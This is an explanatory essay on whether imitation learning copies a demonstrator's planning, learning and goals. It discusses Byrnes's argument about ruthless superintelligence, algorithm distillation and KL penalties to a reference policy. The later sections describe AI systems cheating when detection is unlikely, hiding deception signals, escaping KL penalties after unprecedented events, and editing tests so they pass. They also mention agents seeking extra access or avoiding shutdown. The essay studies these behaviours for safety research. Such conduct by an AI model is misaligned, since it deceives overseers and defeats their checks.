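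Méloux and colleagues applied two standard methods for interpreting a network. First, they looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, then for ways to interpret each part as a series of logical steps. Second, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results, even when values from other inputs were swapped in. Both methods gave several incompatible answers with perfect scores. Different parts could do the job, a single part had several valid interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the swapping test.

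XOR has only four possible inputs, which allow few tests, so a larger task might rule out more of the alternatives. The result still means that finding a planner's steps inside a network doesn't prove that planning is the only correct description of it. Méloux and colleagues discuss the more modest standard of accepting an explanation if it lets people predict or control what the network does. This standard is enough to find out whether the imitator's choice depends on its predicted outcome, even if several descriptions of the rest of the computation remain possible.

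### What each condition preserves

Most of these conditions work only in combination. For example, an imitator that can't see the speed limit will break it no matter how large its network is.

| Condition | Behaviour | Procedure | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in which the developer varied the outcomes | Preserved over the range he tried | Rules out procedures that ignore those outcomes | Separates goals that the changes set against each other |
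| The same information as the demonstrator | Makes a match possible | Makes a match possible | No direct effect |
| Enough capacity and steps | Makes a match possible, though training may not find it | Makes a match possible | No direct effect |
| A learner biased towards the demonstrator's kind of procedure | Helps in situations outside the records | Makes a match more likely | Helps only if the bias also favours her goals |
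| Access to intermediate steps | Often improves the match | Preserved if the action depends on the steps | Helps if the steps show what she was aiming for |
| Several candidates, with questions when they disagree | Limits unlikely events if the true policy is a candidate | Not preserved | Not preserved, but a bad goal can do little |
| No discriminator can tell the two apart | Preserved on average in the situations tested | Not preserved | Not preserved |
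| The same initial weights as the demonstrator | Little or no gain in agreement | Not tested | Can pass on preferences, sometimes only weakly |

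## Demonstrators that keep learning, and reward training added to imitation

The conditions above treat the demonstrator as fixed, but a demonstrator may keep learning. A courier who moves to a new city learns the streets, corrects her estimates and drops routes that worked badly, so after a year she drives differently. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says that most current AI systems don't have it built in. A language model, for example, usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

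A planner needs the ability to keep learning more than most agents do, because its choices are only as good as its world model. An imitator that copied the courier's planning but not her learning would keep using the forecasts it had when training ended. Developers can improve such a system by rewarding it for results, but then it is no longer trained only to imitate.

### Learning with frozen weights

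Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future AI with brain-like learning algorithms, argued in March 2026 that imitation can't in practice copy continual learning. In his example, a developer records a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns Atari games by reward training, as it plays Breakout from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The developer trains a transformer to predict the recorded moves, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The Q-network would have kept improving over the next ten million moves and might have found strategies that appear nowhere in the recording, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

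Write $w_t$ for the Q-network's weights after $t$ updates. Each update has roughly the form

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, g(w_t, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the experience at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the direction of the change. The Q-network's next move depends on $w_t$. The transformer's own weights stay the same, so it has to work out from the history $x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ which move the updated Q-network would make, using only its activations.

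For some learners this is easy. Suppose the courier keeps a single estimate $V$ of the delay on a bridge, and after each trip moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the delay $d_t$ she has just met. After $t$ trips her estimate is

$$V_t = (1-\alpha)^t V_0 + \alpha \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} (1-\alpha)^{t-1-i} d_i$$

This is a weighted sum of past delays. A transformer can add up many terms at once, so one with frozen weights could copy this kind of learning over any history that fits in its input.

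The Q-network's updates don't simplify in this way. The direction $g$ depends on the current weights in a complicated way, so each update needs the result of the one before. Byrnes accepts that activations can mimic a few such updates, but he thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do over millions of updates is to run it. He also accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do better, because it could consider every possible program, including the Q-network's learning algorithm.

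In the discussion of his February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes applies the argument to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least well enough to learn a subject missing from its training data.

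### An unfamiliar branch of mathematics

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Developers train a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text it can take as input at one time, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, though he says nobody has run the experiment.

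His reason is that the concepts build on each other. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, so a reader can't understand the definition without knowing what a matrix does to a vector. A student gets used to each idea over days or weeks before she needs it for the next. A transformer has to take all these steps within its fixed number of layers. If it needs the first twenty layers to work out what a matrix is, it can't start on anything that depends on matrices until the twenty-first, and a long enough chain of new concepts needs more layers than it has. For the next word, it starts again from the first layer with the same weights.

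Transformers store their activations for earlier words, so they don't have to reprocess the whole textbook each time. But a layer can use only what lower layers computed about those words, so storing the activations doesn't make the chain of computation any longer.

Byrnes makes the same point with people. He imagines a series of competent adults who have never encountered linear algebra. Each works on it for one hour and leaves notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent the field, however many took part, because nobody could absorb the notes and add to them within an hour.

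That conclusion depends on how much a good note can shorten the work. Someone who has never multiplied matrices can still picture a stretched rubber sheet and notice that some lines drawn on it keep their direction, which gives them part of the idea of an eigenvector. It isn't obvious how much explanations like this could convey, or whether a model that didn't yet understand a field could come up with them.

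### Notes, stored activations and retraining

Critics of Byrnes's argument replied that a model can write notes to itself. Each token it writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so a 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. But each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, so all 1,000 carry at most 17,000 bits.

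One critic thought that a model might nevertheless write explanations suited to its own early layers. The stored activations at the end of a good explanation would then hold a compact version of the concept, which the model could use when producing later words, almost as if it were in the weights. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors within one pass through the network. That claim covers every possible text, so it is hard to establish by argument. But the critic also doubted that predicting ordinary text would teach a model to write such notes, and thought reward training more likely to. If so, notes may help language models that also get reward training to learn new concepts, without helping those trained only to imitate.

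Others object that the limit Byrnes found applies to transformers rather than to imitation in general. A network that revised a large internal state after every step could in principle use that state as another learner's weights. Byrnes grants this but expects that training would never find such a solution, or that the solution would run far too slowly. In a related proposal, the developer supplies a learning algorithm with adjustable settings and uses imitation to find the settings that best match how a person learns. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle. The proposal resembles procedure cloning in the mazes, where the imitator searched partly because the researchers had built in the structure of the search.

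A simpler remedy is to fine-tune the model from time to time on its own best output. Byrnes objects that the model would also train on its mistakes, become more confident in them, and build on them in the next round. Suppose 1% of its conclusions are wrong, and each new conclusion is right only if all ten earlier ones it relies on are right. Then about 10% of the next set would be wrong, and about 63% of the set after that.

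A reliable check would stop the errors from spreading. In mathematics a program can verify proofs, and the courier can compare her forecast with the time she arrived. But someone who uses a check to decide what the model learns is selecting for results, so the training no longer depends only on the demonstrator's choices.

### Imitating a learner's whole history

The best-known attempt to copy a learner by imitation alone is algorithm distillation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on complete records of other systems learning:

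1. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last successful ones.
2. They trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The history had to span several attempts, so that it showed improvement.
3. They froze the transformer and gave it new tasks. Its own attempts and their rewards then became the history from which it predicted its next action.

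The loss is the one used in behavioural cloning, with the history as part of the situation:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $h$ is the history and $o$ is the current observation. Training never rewards the transformer for scoring well, although its input includes the rewards that the original learner received.

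Laskin and colleagues report that the frozen model improved with experience on new tasks, and needed less experience than the algorithms it had learned from. A second model, trained only on expert play, did not learn this way. The researchers suggest that imitation could turn any reinforcement learning algorithm into one that works inside a network with fixed weights.

One of their tests was a game with ten levers and 100 pulls. 95% of the time in training, the odd-numbered levers were more likely to pay out, while in testing the even-numbered ones were. A model that had just learned to prefer odd levers would have done badly. The distilled model coped better with the change than a system trained with rewards to adapt within its input. The demonstrator was a standard method called UCB, which favours levers with a high average payout and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Averages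 and counts are sums over the history, like the courier's estimate of the delay, so a frozen transformer should be able to copy this learner.

The other tasks involved finding hidden places. In Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 steps to find a goal square it can't see. Each choice of goal counts as a separate task. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* points out that an agent would do well here by following a very simple rule, which is to go back to the same square if an earlier attempt ended in a reward and otherwise wander around. The critic would have been much more impressed if a model trained on Dark Room had learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

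The model had little to learn about each new task. A new Dark Room has 81 possible goals, so once the model has found the reward, it has learned at most 6.3 bits about the task. A harder version with an invisible key and an invisible door has 6,561 combinations, or 12.7 bits. A three-dimensional water maze has infinitely many possible goals, but the model could still solve it by remembering one location. By contrast, the Q-network learning Breakout adjusts a large number of weights, and each adjustment depends on earlier ones.

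The simple rule would also explain why the model trained on experts failed. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* explains that experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of how to respond when an attempt earns no reward. That model could pick a square, find no reward there, and keep going back.

Learning faster than the demonstrator doesn't show that an imitator has copied the demonstrator's way of learning either. Byrnes compares it to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then winning on your second try with the same strategy. You learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn. He suggests testing for this by ending the recording well before the demonstrator reaches its best performance. If the imitator keeps improving beyond everything it saw, as the demonstrator would have,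 it has copied the way the demonstrator learns.

Algorithm distillation is still a partial counterexample to the claim that imitation can't copy learning. With its weights frozen, the model changed its behavior in response to rewards, while a clone trained only on experts' choices did not. This shows that imitation can copy learning when a short summary of the past is enough to choose the next action. It doesn't show whether imitation can copy learning in which each new idea depends on many earlier ones.

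### Two explanations of ability

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* uses the limits of imitation in an argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes observes that random actions would almost never succeed in running innovative companies for years or inventing new sciences, so something must explain how an AI that could do these things finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, or it copies people who already know what to do.

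He expects a system of the first kind to be ruthless unless its developers find a way to prevent it. He means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. If it searches for the best way to make a user happy, it may settle on drugging the user by force. Penalizing it for lying would, in effect, penalize it for getting caught. A system that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't.

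Byrnes then argues that superintelligence will be ruthless by default, whether or not it comes from language models. If language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will stay close to human data and never become superintelligent, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on consequentialism. If someone does find a way to take language models far beyond human data, that too will require consequentialism. He thinks a switch to another method is more likely.

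His two explanations concern where an ability comes from, not how the finished system decides. He says that people invented science and industry through the consequentialism in their brains. An imitator that copied a person's planning would therefore owe its ability to imitation and still be a consequentialist agent in the sense used here. Leela's network, which learned to look ahead by predicting the results of a search, is a small example. His argument is compatible with such an imitator, provided the copied planner keeps human restraints and limits.

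The claim that imitators aren't ruthless agrees with Cohen and Hutter's argument that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The claim depends on which people the system copies and how well it copies them in unfamiliar situations. Several readers of Byrnes's post thought his view of people was too kind, and cited long histories of cruelty. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath. He gave the example of an elderly mother alone with her dying daughter, when no one will ever find out what she does. He expects more than 90% of people in her place to comfort the daughter. He is probably right, but he accepts that an imitator of ordinary people could still be callous toward strangers.

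The claim that imitators must stay close to human data is less secure. One commenter argued that people once invented writing without having seen any, so a perfect imitator of people could invent things too, and language models that can't are imitating badly. Byrnes agreed that his claim was narrower and concerned how people keep learning over long periods. His dilemma therefore holds only if the argument about frozen weights is correct and nobody finds a practical way around it through better imitation.

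He also says little about cases between these extremes. A system that copied very good scientists, made fewer careless mistakes and worked much faster might do a great deal of new science while staying within the range of ideas a person could reach in a year. It wouldn't meet his standard for superintelligence, which involves millions of systems in a sealed virtual world making centuries of progress without outside help. But developers might still find it useful enough to matter.

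### Whether human restraint could survive

An obvious objection to the idea that powerful consequentialism brings ruthlessness is that people plan, learn and invent, yet most of them care about others. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI. He regards the human example as suggestive evidence, but not proof, that a solution exists, since caring about others might also depend on growing up with a human body among other people.

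A language model, however, has already learned to imitate people who have those instincts, and a planner that grew out of it might keep them. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* put the chance above 50% that the system would stay decent if character training (training a model to act as a particular kind of person would) continued alongside whatever else it learned. The commenter pointed out that people interpret new experience in the light of the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. People also choose their own subgoals, and usually notice when success at a subgoal conflicts with something they care about more.

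Byrnes replied that restraint learned from human data would be diluted. A system that kept inventing new fields would have to keep changing its weights, and a growing share of its training would come from its own discoveries. If it began with ten units of human data and added ten units of its own each year, human data would make up 10% of its training data after nine years and 1% after 99.

Continued character training changes this calculation. If it makes up 5% of each year's new data, its share of the total rises towards 5%, while the share of the original human data shrinks towards zero. But these shares don't measure how much each kind of data influences the system. Someone or something also has to judge whether the system's conduct was good, and a planner that learns from those judgments may learn to satisfy the judge.

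The private lane is a simple example of this difficulty. Suppose cheating gains a system 1 point if nobody notices and loses it 20 if someone does. A planner that cares only about points will cheat whenever the chance of detection is below $1/21$, or about 4.8%, while a system that dislikes cheating won't cheat even then. If overseers catch at least 5% of attempts in every kind of training situation, the two behave identically, so their scores don't favor the honest one.

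Another commenter thought the honest system would have an advantage, because it is hard to keep up a false appearance in front of good judges. People who secretly exploit their friends tend to lose them. Developers can also inspect an AI's internal states and repeat a test under different conditions, which nobody can do with a friend. Byrnes thinks that lying tires people emotionally more than intellectually, so it might not tire an AI. He also warns that training against an internal sign of deception could teach a system to hide that sign. These replies show how restraint might be lost, but not that it usually would be, and the system's starting point could matter a great deal. If the model is already honest when reward training begins, and cheating is rarely rewarded, there may be little pressure on it to calculate the odds of detection.

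### What reward training adds to an imitator

The disagreement depends partly on how much reward training changes a language model. Byrnes believes that current models get almost all their abilities from imitation. He cites Karan and Du (2025), Venhoff et al. (2025) and Yue et al. (2025) as evidence that training on automatically checked answers adds little. He says he might be confused if such results stopped appearing and reward-trained models began to find solutions that the original imitator would have produced with a probability of, say, $10^{-100}$, however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

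To see why sampling bears on this, suppose an imitator solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.01)^k$$

If an imitator solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. If reward training raises the success rate of a single attempt to 63%, the model becomes far more useful, but the imitator could already have produced every solution it now gives, given enough attempts. On this picture, reward training mostly selects among things the imitator could already do.

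On long tasks, reward training can produce a complete performance that nobody would ever have seen from the imitator, even though no single step is new. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the imitator gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If reward training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task 61% of the time. With 333 steps at the same 50% rate, the imitator's chance of completing the task is below $10^{-100}$. A clever sampler that could check each step would still find the solution quickly, which is presumably why Byrnes includes that condition.

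So an effect that is small on short problems could still be large for agents that work for hours. One reader of Byrnes's post also objected that reward training takes up a growing part of development, so papers about earlier models may soon stop applying. Byrnes distinguishes how much computing power reward training uses from how much it influences the result. He would be surprised only if imitation's influence became negligible and the system still wasn't ruthless.

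Training on success can make an imitator's procedure more reliable, but it can also move that procedure away from the demonstrator's. It led Searchformer to search differently from A\*, and it made correct answers from one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models less likely to come with valid search traces. Neither system was a large language model.

In the card game that Douglas and colleagues analysed, training on wins made the system more consequentialist in that its choice of opening came to depend on how it would itself play afterwards. Reward training can create this link between a choice and the system's own later behaviour, which records of other people don't contain.

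Byrnes also says what behavior would challenge his view. He would definitely be confused if a developer trained a system from a random start, using only rewards on checkable tasks, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model had so much reward training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still behaved well. These predictions are useful because they concern systems in which imitation has little or no influence. The behavior of ordinary assistants can't easily confirm or refute them, because those assistants combine a great deal of imitation with some reward training.

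### A penalty for straying from the imitator

Developers often try to get the benefits of reward training without losing the demonstrator's restraint. They keep a copy of the imitator, $\pi_0$, and penalise the new policy $\pi$ for departing from it. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward for a whole trip or conversation, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the one from the imitation loss, now comparing the new policy with the imitator. The best policy under this rule multiplies the imitator's probability of each course of action $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

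$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

If $\pi_0$ were the courier herself, and she would never drive into a pedestrian area, then $\pi_0(x)$ would be zero for a route through one, and no reward could raise it. But $\pi_0$ is a model trained on her records, which can't establish with certainty what she would never do, so it might give such a route a probability of one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shortcut through the pedestrian area that earns one extra point becomes 22,000 times as likely relative to her usual route, and the van takes it on about 2% of trips. If the shortcut earns two extra points, the factor is about 485 million, and the van takes it on 99.8% of trips.

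*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, argues that the penalty becomes unreliable when the trusted policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A good predictor assigns some probability to actions that its data haven't ruled out, and a capable reward-seeking agent can look for one that earns a high reward.

The penalty may also fail to accumulate over a long period. In the pharmacist example, 1% are lax and hand over drugs without a signature half the time, while the rest do so 0.1% of the time. Ten violations in a row would give a reward-trained system a divergence of about 69 units from a strict pharmacist, but only about 11.5 from an imitator of the whole group. As before, the first few violations raise the imitator's probability that the pharmacist is lax, so the rest add little to the penalty.

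There is a general version of this for any predictor that averages over possible policies. If it gives a policy $\rho$ an initial weight of $w_\rho$, then following $\rho$ forever costs at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \log \frac{1}{w_\rho}$$

A policy that takes 20 bits to describe might have a weight of $2^{-20}$, in which case its total penalty is at most 13.9, however long the system acts. "Do whatever earns the most reward" could be one of these policies if it is simple enough to have much weight. The demonstrations reduce the weight of policies that contradict them, so the penalty can still be strong in familiar situations. It is weakest after something unprecedented has happened, because a policy that copies the demonstrator until then and seeks reward afterward doesn't contradict any of the demonstrations.

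A larger $\beta$ helps, but the developer loses some of the improvement they wanted. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it. The imitator that asks for help when its candidates disagree offers a different kind of protection. If the true policy is among the candidates, an action that this policy would never take keeps a probability of zero, even when multiplied by a reward factor.

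### Misconduct by agents that have had both kinds of training

Suppose a coding agent can't make a program pass its tests, so it edits the tests. This could be consequentialist behaviour learned by imitating people who cut corners to reach a goal. But reward training might have caused it directly, if earlier edits of this kind earned a passing score. If reward training would have produced the behaviour anyway, we learn almost nothing from it about what the model would have done after imitation training alone.

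The behaviour could also arise without a plan. A language model continues in whatever character its input suggests, and a message about an impossible deadline may suggest a programmer who cheats. Marks and colleagues explained Claude Opus 4's talk of a secret paperclip goal in a similar way. Readers can't tell these causes apart from an incident report that gives only the agent's actions.

A fair comparison would start with three copies of a model that has finished imitation training. The developer would leave one unchanged, train the second with rewards, and give the third the same amount of further imitation training, in case extra training of any kind changed the result. All three would then continue the same half-finished records of work, including some in which cheating, seeking extra access or avoiding being switched off would help with the task. The records should show both careful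 and careless workers, because a pure imitator will tend to continue in the manner of whichever worker it is shown. The developer should also vary whether the misconduct would succeed. A model that edits a program's tests only when this would make them pass is more likely to be choosing actions by their predicted outcomes than one that edits them whenever the programmer in the record sounds desperate.

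The same caution applies when Byrnes's imaginary opponent, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, cites the decency of today's language models as evidence about future AI. Developers have rewarded those models for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests, so their good behavior is no better evidence of what imitation alone produces than their misbehavior is.
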